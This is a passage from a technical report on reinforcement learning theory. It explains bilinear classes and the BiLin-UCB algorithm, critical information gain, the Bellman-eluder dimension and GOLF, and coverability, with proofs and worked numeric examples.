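| | Either door | Reward in room 1 | Reward in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | opens | 1 | 0 |
| Base model 2 | stays shut | 0 | 1 |

Let $\alpha$ be the weight on base model 1 at step 1 and $\beta$ its weight at step 2. Then a door opens with probability $\alpha$, and the expected rewards in rooms 1 and 2 are $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. The true weights are $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, so door 1 is worth 0.3 and door 2 is worth 0.2. Suppose two wrong hypotheses, $f^1$ and $f^2$, both have $\alpha=0.8$, with $\beta=1$ in $f^1$ and $\beta=0$ in $f^2$. Door 1 is then optimal under $f^1$ and door 2 under $f^2$, and each hypothesis predicts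 a value of 0.8 for its optimal door.

Suppose the learner uses the ordinary Bellman error at step 1. On data from door $i$, the average error of a hypothesis is $(\alpha-0.5)$ times the value that the hypothesis itself assigns to room $i$. With a row for the hypothesis that gathers the data and a column for the one under test, the errors are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The data from $f^1$ are not evidence against $f^2$, even though both hypotheses make exactly the same mistake about $\alpha$. Because $f^2$ assigns room 1 a value of zero, its mistake about the door does not affect its predictions there.

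The discrepancy function that Du and colleagues use takes the next-step values from $g$, the hypothesis that gathered the data:

$$\ell_g(o_h,f)=\theta_h^\top\Big(\psi(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{s'}\phi(s_h,a_h,s')\,V_{g,h+1}(s')\Big)-r_h-V_{g,h+1}(s_{h+1}).$$

Now $f^2$ predicts that the value behind door 1, as measured by $f^1$, is 0.8. When the door opens, the observed value is 1 and the discrepancy is $-0.2$; when it stays shut, the observed value is 0 and the discrepancy is 0.8. Each happens half the time, so the average discrepancy is 0.3. All four entries of the table become 0.3, so its rank drops from 2 to 1, and one batch of data from door 1 is enough to reject both hypotheses.

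The general calculation is short. Under the true weights the average discrepancy is zero, so for other weights it is

$$(\theta_h-\theta^*_h)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}\Big[\psi(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{s'}\phi(s_h,a_h,s')\,V_{g,h+1}(s')\Big].$$

Hence $W_h(f)=\theta_h$, and $X_h(g)$ is the expectation on the right. In the example, $W_1(f^2)-W_1(f^*)=(0.3,-0.3)$ and $X_1(f^1)=(1,0)$, whose inner product is 0.3.

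If the learner instead used one fixed value function for all tests, the rank would stay low but the bounding condition would fail. For example, if every test used the values of $f^2$, data from door 1 would give an average discrepancy of 0 for every hypothesis, even though $f^1$ has a Bellman error of 0.3 under its own policy. The value function must be that of $f$ when $f$ gathers its own data, and it must be the same for all $f$ tested on a given batch. $V_g$ meets both requirements.

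With more doors, the difference can be large. Suppose there are $N$ doors and each room $i$ offers a choice between a safe reward $c_i$, different for every room, and a risky reward with mean $\beta$. The value of room $i$ under a hypothesis is then $\max(c_i,\beta)$. As functions of $\beta$, these $N$ values are linearly independent because each has its kink in a different place. The table built from $V_g$ still has rank 1, but the table of Q-type Bellman errors can have rank $N$ if every door is the greedy choice under some hypothesis, which can be arranged by adding small known rewards for choosing a door.

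### Bilinear MDPs

The similar name "bilinear MDP" refers to a narrower model. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use it for MDPs whose transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s'),$$

where the learner knows both feature maps and only the matrix $M$ is unknown. The two vectors describe a state-action pair and a next state, and their product is a probability. In a bilinear class the vectors describe two hypotheses, the learner does not know them, and their product measures a prediction error.

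Lin and colleagues note that linear MDPs are more general than bilinear MDPs, since setting $\mu(s')=M\psi(s')$ writes a bilinear MDP as a linear one. A bilinear MDP whose rewards are also linear in $\phi$ therefore gives rise to a bilinear class. The converse fails because low occupancy complexity and linear $Q^*/V^*$ do not require the transition probabilities to be linear in any known features.

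Du and colleagues define bilinear classes using embeddings of hypotheses, and their theorem bounds the number of episodes, not the running time. Surveys sometimes blur these distinctions. Steier, for example, defines a bilinear class by a factorisation through embeddings of state-action pairs and of states, and credits such classes with polynomial-time algorithms.

### How BiLin-UCB works

The learning algorithm for bilinear classes is BiLin-UCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a common name for optimistic methods. Its inputs are a number of rounds $K$, a batch size $n$ and a confidence radius $R$. Let $\hat L_{i,h}(f)$ be the average of $\ell_{f_i}(o_h,f)$ over the transitions that the learner collected at step $h$ in round $i$. Round $t$ has two parts:

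1. Among the hypotheses that satisfy $\sum_{i<t}\hat L_{i,h}(f)^2\le R^2$ at every step $h$, choose the one with the highest predicted value, and call it $f_t$.
2. For every step $h$, collect $n$ transitions by following $\pi_{f_t}$ up to that step and the estimation policy at it.

After $K$ rounds the algorithm outputs the best of the $K$ policies. The learner can identify a nearly best one by running each policy for another $n$ episodes, which at most doubles the total number of episodes. A round takes $n$ episodes with on-policy estimation, because the same episodes provide transitions for all $H$ steps, but $nH$ episodes with random actions, because each step needs its own batch.

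OLIVE finds one step with a large error and eliminates hypotheses using data from that step. BiLin-UCB collects data at every step and eliminates a hypothesis when the sum of its squared discrepancies over all rounds so far is too large, so many small discrepancies can eliminate it just as one large discrepancy can. An eliminated hypothesis never returns, because this sum never decreases. BiLin-UCB runs for a number of rounds fixed in advance and has no stopping test.

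### Why some round must succeed

The proof assumes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the batch average $\hat L_{i,h}(f)$ is within $\omega$ of its expectation simultaneously for all hypotheses $f$, rounds $i$ and steps $h$. The radius is $R=\omega\sqrt K$.

**$f^*$ remains feasible.** The expected discrepancy of $f^*$ is zero in every batch, so each of its batch averages is at most $\omega$ in absolute value. The squares of these averages sum to at most $K\omega^2=R^2$, so the constraints never exclude $f^*$.

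**The choice is optimistic.** Since $f^*$ is always available, $V_{f_t}\ge V^*$. The optimism argument used for OLIVE, together with the bounding condition, then gives

$$V^*-V^{\pi_{f_t}}\le\sum_{h=1}^H\mathcal{E}_h(f_t,\pi_{f_t})\le\sum_{h=1}^H\big|\langle\Delta_{t,h},\,x_{t,h}\rangle\big|,$$

where $\Delta_{t,h}=W_h(f_t)-W_h(f^*)$ and $x_{t,h}=X_h(f_t)$. The loss of the chosen policy is at most a sum of $H$ bilinear forms.

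**Past data constrain each form.** The hypothesis $f_t$ passed the test on all earlier batches. Allowing for estimation error and using $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$, this means that

$$\sum_{i<t}\langle\Delta_{t,h},x_{i,h}\rangle^2\le4K\omega^2.$$

So $\Delta_{t,h}$ has small inner products with the old vectors. The inner product that matters is the one with the new vector $x_{t,h}$, and it can still be large if $x_{t,h}$ points in a new direction.

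To measure how new a direction is, define the matrix $\Sigma_{t,h}=\lambda I+\sum_{i<t}x_{i,h}x_{i,h}^\top$ for a small $\lambda>0$, and the novelty of $x_{t,h}$ as $x_{t,h}^\top\Sigma_{t,h}^{-1}x_{t,h}$. With $\lambda=1$, for instance, a unit vector that the learner has already seen 99 times has novelty $1/100$, while a unit vector perpendicular to all earlier ones has novelty 1. If $B_W$ bounds the length of the vectors $W_h(f)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

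$$\langle\Delta_{t,h},x_{t,h}\rangle^2\le\big(4\lambda B_W^2+4K\omega^2\big)\cdot x_{t,h}^\top\Sigma_{t,h}^{-1}x_{t,h}.$$

**Novelty runs out.** Adding $xx^\top$ to $\Sigma$ multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by exactly $1+x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. Taking logarithms and summing over all the rounds gives the elliptical potential lemma:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\ln\big(1+x_{t,h}^\top\Sigma_{t,h}^{-1}x_{t,h}\big)=\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_{K+1,h}}{\det(\lambda I)}\le d\,\ln\Big(1+\frac{KB_X^2}{d\lambda}\Big),$$

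where $B_X$ bounds the length of the vectors $X_h(f)$. The left side has $K$ terms, but the right side grows only logarithmically with $K$.

Summing over the steps as well adds a factor of $H$ on the right. Once $K$ exceeds that total, which happens when $K$ is about $dH$ times a logarithm, some round must have a combined sum over its $H$ steps of at most 1. All the terms are nonnegative, so in that round each is at most 1, and the novelty is at most $e-1<2$ at every step simultaneously. With $\lambda=\omega^2/B_W^2$, the policy of that round satisfies

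$$V^*-V^{\pi_{f_t}}\le3H\omega\sqrt{K+1}.$$

The lemma comes from the theory of linear bandits, one-step problems in which the expected reward is linear in known features of the action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes it as one of the two main ingredients in the analysis of LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm for such problems. There, the lemma shows that the uncertainty about the chosen actions cannot stay large. In a bilinear class, choosing a hypothesis plays the role of choosing an action. Du and colleagues consider this proof substantially simpler than earlier ones. It tracks the growing collection of vectors $X$ that the learner has tried, while the ellipsoid argument for OLIVE tracked the shrinking region of vectors $W$ that the tests had not ruled out.

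### The sample bound

Everything now depends on how fast $\omega$ shrinks with the batch size. Du and colleagues leave this as a separate question, which makes their theorem a reduction to supervised learning: any class of hypotheses will do if averages over a fixed distribution converge for all of its members at once. For a finite class with discrepancies of size at most $H+1$, $\omega$ is of order $H\sqrt{\log|F|/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. To bring the loss down to $\epsilon$, the learner needs a batch size of order $dH^5\log|F|/\epsilon^2$. There are about $dH$ rounds with $H$ batches each, for a total of order

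$$\frac{d^2H^7\log|F|}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithmic factors and a factor of $\log(1/\delta)$.

This bound assumes a reward of at most 1 per step, so an episode can yield up to $H$, while OLIVE's bound assumes at most 1 for the whole episode. An error of $\epsilon$ on OLIVE's scale is an error of $H\epsilon$ on this one, so converting to OLIVE's scale turns $H^7$ into $H^5$. OLIVE's bound for V-type Bellman rank is $d^2H^3A\log|F|/\epsilon^2$. BiLin-UCB's bound for the same problems also has a factor of $A$, so it is larger by a factor of $H^2$, which is 100 for ten steps. One factor of $H$ comes from collecting a separate batch at every step. The other comes from the radius, which has to allow for errors in all of the roughly $dH$ rounds, while OLIVE's threshold has to allow for only about $d$ rounds per step.

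On-policy estimation removes one factor of $H$ and the dependence on the number of actions, so the bound also applies when there are infinitely many actions. For linear Bellman complete classes, linear mixture MDPs and linear $Q^*/V^*$, the hypotheses form a continuum and a term of order $d$ replaces $\log|F|$, which gives a bound of $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ for all three. Du and colleagues list better bounds from earlier specialised algorithms, $d^2H^3/\epsilon^2$ for linear Bellman complete classes and $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ for linear mixture MDPs. The general theorem is more useful for linear $Q^*/V^*$, which was a new model.

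The theorem is a PAC result and does not bound regret, because its proof shows only that at least one of the $K$ policies is good. The others may be far from optimal. Du and colleagues conjectured that regret bounds were possible without completeness, and *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2022) later derived regret bounds for bilinear classes by a different method.

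### Critical information gain

The dimension $d$ enters the proof only through the elliptical potential lemma, as a bound on the logarithm of a determinant. That logarithm can be small even when the vectors have infinitely many coordinates, as they do in kernel methods, where the features of a state and action live in an infinite-dimensional space. For a set $\mathcal{X}$ of vectors, the maximum information gain after $k$ rounds is

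$$\gamma_k(\lambda;\mathcal{X})=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_k\in\mathcal{X}}\ln\det\Big(I+\frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^kx_ix_i^\top\Big).$$

Let $\gamma_k$ be the sum of the information gains at the $H$ steps after $k$ rounds. The proof requires enough rounds for the average gain per round, $\gamma_k/k$, to be at most 1. Du and colleagues call the smallest such $k$ the critical information gain, and BiLin-UCB runs for this many rounds. In $d$ dimensions, the critical information gain at one step is at most about $3d\ln(1+3B_X^2/\lambda)$, which recovers the earlier theorem.

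For an infinite-dimensional example, let $\mathcal{X}$ contain one vector along each coordinate axis, with lengths $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18$ and so on. With $\lambda=0.01$, the most informative sequence starts with the longest vectors and soon repeats them, because the later ones are too short to add much information. The gain is 9.06 after 9 rounds and 9.38 after 10, so the critical information gain is 10. Making $\lambda$ a hundred times smaller, as larger batches would, raises the critical information gain only to 38.

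If all the vectors have length 1 instead, each new axis adds $\ln(101)\approx4.6$ to the gain when $\lambda=0.01$. The total gain stays above $k$ while new axes remain, so with infinitely many axes the critical information gain is infinite.

The infinite-dimensional theorem uses the same quantity a second time, because the learner still has to estimate discrepancies for infinitely many hypotheses at once. The proof repeatedly picks the most novel feature vector until all the remaining ones have low novelty. A weight vector's predictions then depend almost entirely on its component in the span of the chosen vectors, so a finite grid in that span can approximate the whole class. For linear $Q^*/V^*$, the final loss is of order $H^2\sqrt{D_1D_2/n}$ up to logarithms, with no explicit dependence on the number of coordinates. Here $D_1$ is the critical information gain of the vectors $X_h(f)$,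 and $D_2$ is, up to a logarithmic factor, that of the features.

Some such condition is necessary. Bounds on the lengths of the weight and feature vectors are enough for efficient learning in infinite-dimensional contextual bandits, but Du and colleagues show that they are not enough over many steps. Their example is the tree with one good path, here with two actions and a noiseless reward. Each state-action pair has its own coordinate, so all features and weights have length 1, and the class is Bellman complete. Finding the reward still takes on the order of $2^H$ episodes. The critical information gain is exponentially large because the tree has about $2^H$ unit vectors along different axes.

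Zhong and colleagues also use information gain to show that bilinear classes fall under their generalized eluder coefficient.

### Extending the definition

Witness rank does not quite fit the definition, because the misfit is a maximum over many test functions and is only an upper bound on the low-rank matrix. Du and colleagues therefore define a generalised bilinear class, in which the discrepancy $\ell_g(o_h,f,\nu)$ also depends on a test function $\nu$. The conditions become

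$$\big|\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi_f)\big|\le\xi\big(|\langle\Delta_h(f),X_h(f)\rangle|\big),\qquad\Big|\max_\nu\mathbb{E}_g\big[\ell_g(o_h,f,\nu)\big]\Big|\ge\zeta\big(|\langle\Delta_h(f),X_h(g)\rangle|\big),$$

with $\Delta_h(f)=W_h(f)-W_h(f^*)$, and the average discrepancy of $f^*$ must be zero for every $\nu$. Both functions are zero at zero and increasing; $\xi$ must also be concave, and the slope of $\zeta$ must stay above some positive number. An inequality is enough in the estimation condition because the proof only uses it to conclude that a hypothesis with small discrepancies has small inner products. Witness rank corresponds to $\zeta(x)=x$ and $\xi(x)=x/\kappa$.

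The kernelised nonlinear regulator, a model of continuous control, shows how far the discrepancy can depart from the Bellman error. The next state is $U^*_h\phi(s_h,a_h)$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, for a known feature map $\phi$ and an unknown matrix $U^*_h$. The value functions can be extremely complicated, so the learner tests a candidate matrix $U_h$ by its squared prediction error,

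$$\ell_g(o_h,f)=\|U_h\phi(s_h,a_h)-s_{h+1}\|^2-c,$$

where $c$ is the expected squared length of the noise. This formula contains neither rewards nor values. Its average under $\pi_g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}\|(U_h-U^*_h)\phi(s_h,a_h)\|^2=\big\langle(U_h-U^*_h)^\top(U_h-U^*_h),\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}[\phi\phi^\top]\big\rangle,$$

an inner product of two matrices (treated as long vectors), one of which depends on $f$ and the other on $g$. The Bellman error is at most a constant times $H/\sigma$ times the square root of this quantity when $f=g$, so $\xi$ is a square-root function. The square root makes the guarantee weaker. If the estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the bound on the final loss shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, and the number of episodes grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

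Later work also adapts the definition to rewards that an adversary may change. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) uses a hybrid bilinear class, whose discrepancy function also takes a reward function as input. A hypothesis with the right transitions must then pass the test for every reward function, not only the one the learner faced.

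## Bellman-eluder dimension and coverability

Bellman rank, witness rank and bilinear classes all use inner products of hidden vectors to limit how often hypotheses that fit the past data can fail on new data. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for bandit problems, measures this limit directly and applies to any class of functions, linear or not.

### The eluder dimension

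Suppose a learner wants to know a linear function $g(x)=\theta^\top x$ on $\mathbb{R}^3$. The values at $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ determine the value at $(2,-3,0)$, but not the value at $(0,0,1)$. If the earlier values in a sequence never determine the next one, each point must be linearly independent of its predecessors, so the sequence has at most three points. The eluder dimension is the maximum length of such a sequence for an arbitrary function class. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014), an early application to reinforcement learning, presents it as an analogue of linear dimension that allows for nonlinear and approximate dependence.

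The exact definition has a tolerance $\epsilon$. A point $x$ is $\epsilon$-independent of $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if the class contains two functions $g$ and $g'$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(x_i)-g'(x_i)\big)^2}\le\epsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad g(x)-g'(x)>\epsilon.$$

The two functions nearly agree on all the earlier points but disagree at $x$. The eluder dimension at accuracy $\epsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$, every point is $\epsilon'$-independent of the points before it.

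The tolerance makes the count larger than the linear dimension. Take the functions $g(x)=\theta x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and set $\epsilon=0.1$. Two such functions differ in slope by at most 2, so the first point must exceed 0.05. Each later point must exceed the square root of the sum of the squares of its predecessors. The points can therefore lie just above 0.05, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1, 0.14, 0.2, 0.28, 0.4, 0.57 and 0.8, but an eleventh would have to exceed 1. The dimension is 10, and at $\epsilon=0.01$ it is 17. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that the dimension is of order $d\log(R/\epsilon)$ for linear functions of $d$ variables with weight vectors of length at most $R$.

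### From points to policies

A learner in a large state space rarely sees the same state twice, so it cannot measure a hypothesis's error at a single state. It can estimate an average over the states that a policy reaches. Jin and colleagues therefore replace the points by probability distributions. A distribution $\nu$ is $\epsilon$-independent of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if some function $g$ in the class has

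$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[g]\big)^2}\le\epsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad\big|\mathbb{E}_\nu[g]\big|>\epsilon.$$

The distributional eluder dimension is again the length of the longest sequence of independent members. Its definition uses a single function $g$ instead of a pair because $g$ will be an error, which is already a difference between two functions.

The Bellman-eluder dimension applies this count to the Bellman residuals $f_h-\mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}$ of the hypotheses in $F$. It uses the distributions of the state and action at step $h$ under the greedy policies of $F$, and takes the largest value over all steps. In terms of the Bellman error matrix, it is the length of the longest list of roll-in policies in which each policy's row has a large error for some hypothesis whose errors are small in the rows of all earlier policies on the list. For the robot with two hidden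 rooms, a candidate with no error behind doors 1 and 2 has no average error in either room, so it has none behind door 3 either. If the Bellman rank is $d$, the Bellman-eluder dimension is at most about $d$ times a logarithm.

Jin and colleagues also allow a second choice of distributions, which puts all the probability on a single state and action. If the class is Bellman complete, each residual is a difference between two functions in the class, so the dimension under this choice is at most the eluder dimension of the class. A problem counts as easy if the dimension is small under either choice. It can be small under the first choice because the environment limits where policies go, even if the hypotheses are neural networks. The second choice depends only on the functions and covers cases that Bellman rank misses, such as generalised linear functions $\sigma(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))$ with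 a known increasing $\sigma$.

### GOLF

Jin and colleagues' algorithm is GOLF, for "Global Optimism based on Local Fitting". It keeps all the transitions seen so far, sorted by step. For each step $h$ and each pair of functions it uses the squared loss

$$L_h(g,f_{h+1})=\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(g(s,a)-r-\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\Big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the stored transitions at step $h$. In each episode the learner does the following:

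1. Among the hypotheses in the confidence set, it picks the one with the highest predicted value, $f_t$.
2. It follows the greedy policy $\pi_t$ of $f_t$ for one episode and stores the $H$ transitions.
3. It recomputes the confidence set, which contains every $f$ in $F$ with $L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})\le\min_{g\in G_h}L_h(g,f_{h+1})+\beta$ at every step $h$.

Here $G$ is a helper class, which may be $F$ itself, and $\beta$ is of order $\log(NTH/\delta)$, where $N$ is the covering number of the two classes together. Fitted Q-iteration, an older algorithm, works backwards from the last step and sets $f_h$ to the function that minimises the loss. GOLF instead keeps every function whose loss is close to the minimum and chooses optimistically among them.

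OLIVE collects a new batch of episodes in each round and then discards it, whereas GOLF updates after every episode and reuses all its data. This makes a regret bound possible for GOLF.

### Why the squared loss needs completeness

Write $y=r_h+\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')$ for the target that $f_h$ has to predict. Given the state and action, the target has mean $\mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}(s,a)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_h(s,a)-y)^2\,\big|\,s,a\big]=\big(f_h(s,a)-\mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}(s,a)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y\mid s,a).$$

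The first term is the squared Bellman error, which the learner has to estimate. The variance is a problem because it depends on $f_{h+1}$ and so differs between hypotheses.

In the two-step example from the start of the report, going right leads to $u$ or $v$ with equal probability, and these states are worth 0.2 and 0.8 under $Q^*$. The target for $Q^*$ is therefore 0.2 or 0.8 and its prediction is 0.5, so its expected loss is 0.09, all of it due to variance in the target. Suppose a wrong hypothesis also predicts 0.5 for going right but values both $u$ and $v$ at 0.4. Its target is always 0.4, so its loss is 0.01, and minimizing the plain squared loss on these data would select it over $Q^*$.

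If the learner had two independent next states from the same state and action, it could multiply the two resulting errors to get an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error. In a large state space it gets only one next state for each state and action, which is known as the double-sampling problem.

GOLF instead subtracts the loss of the best function in the helper class. If that class contains $\mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}$, its smallest expected loss is the variance, so the subtraction leaves the squared Bellman error. In the example, this error is 0 for $Q^*$ and 0.01 for the wrong hypothesis.

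Without completeness, the subtraction removes too much. In the earlier incomplete class, made of $Q^*$ and $f$, the Bellman operator turns the second-step values of $f$ into 0.8 for left and 0.7 for right. For left, $Q^*$ predicts 0.4 and $f$ predicts 0.9, so $f$ is closer; for right, both predict 0.5. Therefore $f$ has the smallest loss in the class on any first-step data and passes the test, despite Bellman errors of 0.1 for left and $-0.2$ for right. Adding the missing function to the helper class lets the test detect both errors.

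Enlarging $F$ can break completeness, as adding $f$ did here, because the helper class must also contain the target $\mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}$ of each new function. The learner cannot compute that target without knowing the transitions. A bigger neural network may therefore approximate $Q^*$ better but lose GOLF's guarantee. Enlarging only the helper class cannot break completeness, and its only drawback is a larger $\log N$, but it is hard to know how large the class must be.

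OLIVE avoids the issue by averaging the errors over a batch before comparing them with a threshold, so the noise in the next state cancels out. Jin and colleagues show that OLIVE also learns every problem with low Bellman-eluder dimension assuming only realizability, but it needs more episodes.

### The regret bound in three steps

The first step is the same optimism argument as for OLIVE. With high probability, $Q^*$ stays in the confidence set throughout, so the regret is at most the average Bellman error of $f_t$ under its own policy $\pi_t$, summed over episodes and steps.

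The second step turns membership of the confidence set into a statement about past policies. By completeness and a concentration argument, at every step $h$,

$$\sum_{i<t}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[(f_{t,h}-\mathcal{B}_hf_{t,h+1})(s_h,a_h)\big]\Big)^2\le O(\beta).$$

The regret depends on the errors of $f_t$ under the new policy $\pi_t$, while this inequality bounds its errors under the old ones. The third step, a pigeonhole argument, connects the two through the Bellman-eluder dimension $d$. Fix a time step and suppose that the new error exceeds $\epsilon$ in $m$ episodes. In each of these episodes, if the new distribution depends on a group of old ones, the squared errors of $f_t$ on that group sum to more than $\epsilon^2$. Since the squared errors on all the old distributions sum to at most about $\beta$, the new distribution can depend on at most about $\beta/\epsilon^2$ disjoint groups.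 But a group can hold at most $d$ distributions before every further one depends on it, so in one of the $m$ episodes the new distribution depends on about $m/d$ disjoint groups. Hence $m$ is at most about $d\beta/\epsilon^2$, up to an additive term of order $d$.

It follows that the $k$-th largest error is at most about $\sqrt{d\beta/k}$. Adding these up over $T$ episodes gives about $2\sqrt{d\beta T}$, and adding up the $H$ steps gives

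$$\text{Regret}(T)\le O\big(H\sqrt{d\,T\log N}\big)$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear. Converted to a PAC guarantee, the bound is $H^2d\log N/\epsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $dH$ below the bound for the Q-type version of OLIVE. With $d=5$, $H=10$, a million hypotheses and $\epsilon=0.1$, and again without constants and further logarithms, this is about $7\times10^5$ episodes instead of $3.5\times10^7$.

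### Few nonlinear classes have a small eluder dimension

When the environment does not limit where policies go, the bound is useful only if the function class has small eluder dimension. For generalised linear functions, the known upper bound on this dimension is the linear one multiplied by $(L/\mu)^2$, where $L$ and $\mu$ are the largest and smallest slopes of $\sigma$. Li and colleagues showed that a class can have small eluder dimension without being generalised linear in a small number of dimensions. Their example is the class of parity functions, each of which multiplies together some subset of $d$ inputs that are $+1$ or $-1$. Parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so their eluder dimension is at most $d$. Writing them as generalised linear functions with any increasing $\sigma$ takes at least $2^{d/2}-1$ dimensions, which is about a million for $d=40$. However, parities are very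 different from the functions that practitioners use.

Even a single ReLU neuron can have a very large eluder dimension. It computes $\max(\theta^\top x+b,\,0)$, whose smallest slope is zero. Given a set of unit vectors that point in clearly different directions, for each vector $u$ there is a neuron that is positive at $u$ and zero at all the others. A neuron's values at any number of these vectors therefore can't be used to predict its value at the next. The number of such vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of $(R/4\epsilon)^{d/2}$ on the eluder dimension, where $R$ bounds the length of the parameter vector $(\theta,b)$. For $R=2$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $d=20$, this is $10^{10}$.

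Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently found the same obstacle and showed that a better analysis cannot always remove it. A reward given by a neuron of this kind is zero except in a tiny cap around one direction, and every algorithm needs a number of trials exponential in $d$ to find the cap. For some classes, though, the eluder dimension is too pessimistic. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* treats a single-neuron class where a different algorithm does better than the exponential eluder dimension suggests. The exact class matters because Dong and colleagues' example needs the offset $b$ to make the reward zero outside the cap.

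Dong and colleagues' other negative result shows that an optimistic learner can need exponentially many trials on an easy problem. In their example, the true reward is linear, but the learner's class contains two-layer networks. The learner keeps trying actions for which some network not yet ruled out predicts a high reward, and each failure rules out only an exponentially small part of the class. Their own algorithm is not optimistic and looks only for a local maximum of the reward.

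A recent fix addresses a milder problem. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, has a positive slope everywhere, but its smallest slope for inputs between $-S$ and $S$ is of order $e^{-S}$. At $S=10$ that slope is below 1/20,000. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with $S$, given enough input variables, so the problem is not just a loose upper bound. This growth undermines regret bounds that are supposed to shrink when the best achievable cost is small. In online advertising, for example, even the best advertisement rarely gets a click, and the sigmoid is nearly flat at click rates near zero.

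The original definition takes the longest sequence over all tolerances $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$. Bakhtiari and colleagues apply a version of it to the excess loss of each function over the true one and allow only tolerances below a cap. The witnesses then have to be close to the true function on the past data, and for a small enough cap the dimension falls back to order $d$ times a logarithm. In the bandit bound, the factor $e^S$ moves from the main term, which grows with $\sqrt T$, to a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. They extend the method to reinforcement learning with a variant of GOLF. The fix does not cover ReLU neurons, because it still assumes the slope of $\sigma$ is positive everywhere.

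### Coverability

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, start from offline learning, where the standard assumption is that the past data cover everything any policy might do. Let $\rho^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The coverability of an environment is

$$C=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \max_{\pi,h,s,a}\ \frac{\rho^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

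where each $\mu_h$ is a distribution over states and actions and $\pi$ ranges over the greedy policies of $F$. If someone handed the learner data drawn from the best $\mu$, and the class were complete, fitted Q-iteration would succeed with a number of samples polynomial in $C$. Xie and colleagues asked what it is worth to an online learner that such a $\mu$ merely exists.

An equivalent formula makes $C$ easier to compute. For each state and action take the highest probability that any policy gives it, add these up, and take the largest sum over steps:

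$$C=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\max_\pi\rho^\pi_h(s,a).$$

If $\rho^\pi_h\le C\mu_h$ for every policy, the maxima over policies satisfy the same bound, so they sum to at most $C$. Conversely, choosing $\mu_h$ proportional to the maxima attains this bound. For the robot with three doors, the maximum probability is 1 for room $u$ and 0.8 for room $v$, so the sum over states is 1.8. Splitting each room into millions of camera images leaves the sum unchanged. With $A$ actions in each room, $C$ is at most $1.8A$.

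Irrelevant noise does not raise the bound either. Suppose the images also show traffic outside the window, which evolves by itself and never affects the rewards or the robot's movements. Xie and colleagues show that $C$ is still at most $A$ times the number of states the robot can influence, even though policies may react to the traffic.

Under coverability and completeness, GOLF has regret of order $H\sqrt{C\,T\log|F|}$, up to logarithmic factors, without any change to the algorithm. The proof begins with the same step as the earlier one, then treats each state-action pair separately. Let $\mu$ be the best covering distribution, which is used only in the analysis. A pair is in its burn-in phase until the past policies' probabilities of visiting it sum to $C\mu_h(s,a)$. One more episode can add at most $C\mu_h(s,a)$, so the visit probabilities in this phase sum to at most $2C\mu_h(s,a)$.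 Summed over all pairs, the burn-in contributes at most $2C$ per step, however many pairs there are.

After burn-in, write $\rho_t$ for the visiting probabilities in episode $t$, $R_t$ for their sum over earlier episodes, and $\delta_t$ for the Bellman residual of $f_t$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_t\sum_{s,a}\rho_t|\delta_t|\le\sqrt{\sum_t\sum_{s,a}\frac{\rho_t^2}{R_t}}\cdot\sqrt{\sum_t\sum_{s,a}R_t\,\delta_t^2}.$$

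The confidence set keeps the second factor, the squared error on past data, below order $\sqrt{\beta T}$. In the first factor, the sum of $\rho_t/R_t$ for one pair grows only like $\log T$. The remaining $\rho_t$ is at most the pair's maximum probability, and these maxima add up to at most $C$. The product of the two factors is of order $\sqrt{C\beta T\log T}$.

This argument needs the average of the squared error, while Jin and colleagues' proof needs only the square of the average error, which is smaller because positive and negative errors can cancel. Because the squared loss leads to the completeness assumption, Xie and colleagues left open whether coverability and realizability suffice without completeness.

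### Small coverability, large Bellman-eluder dimension

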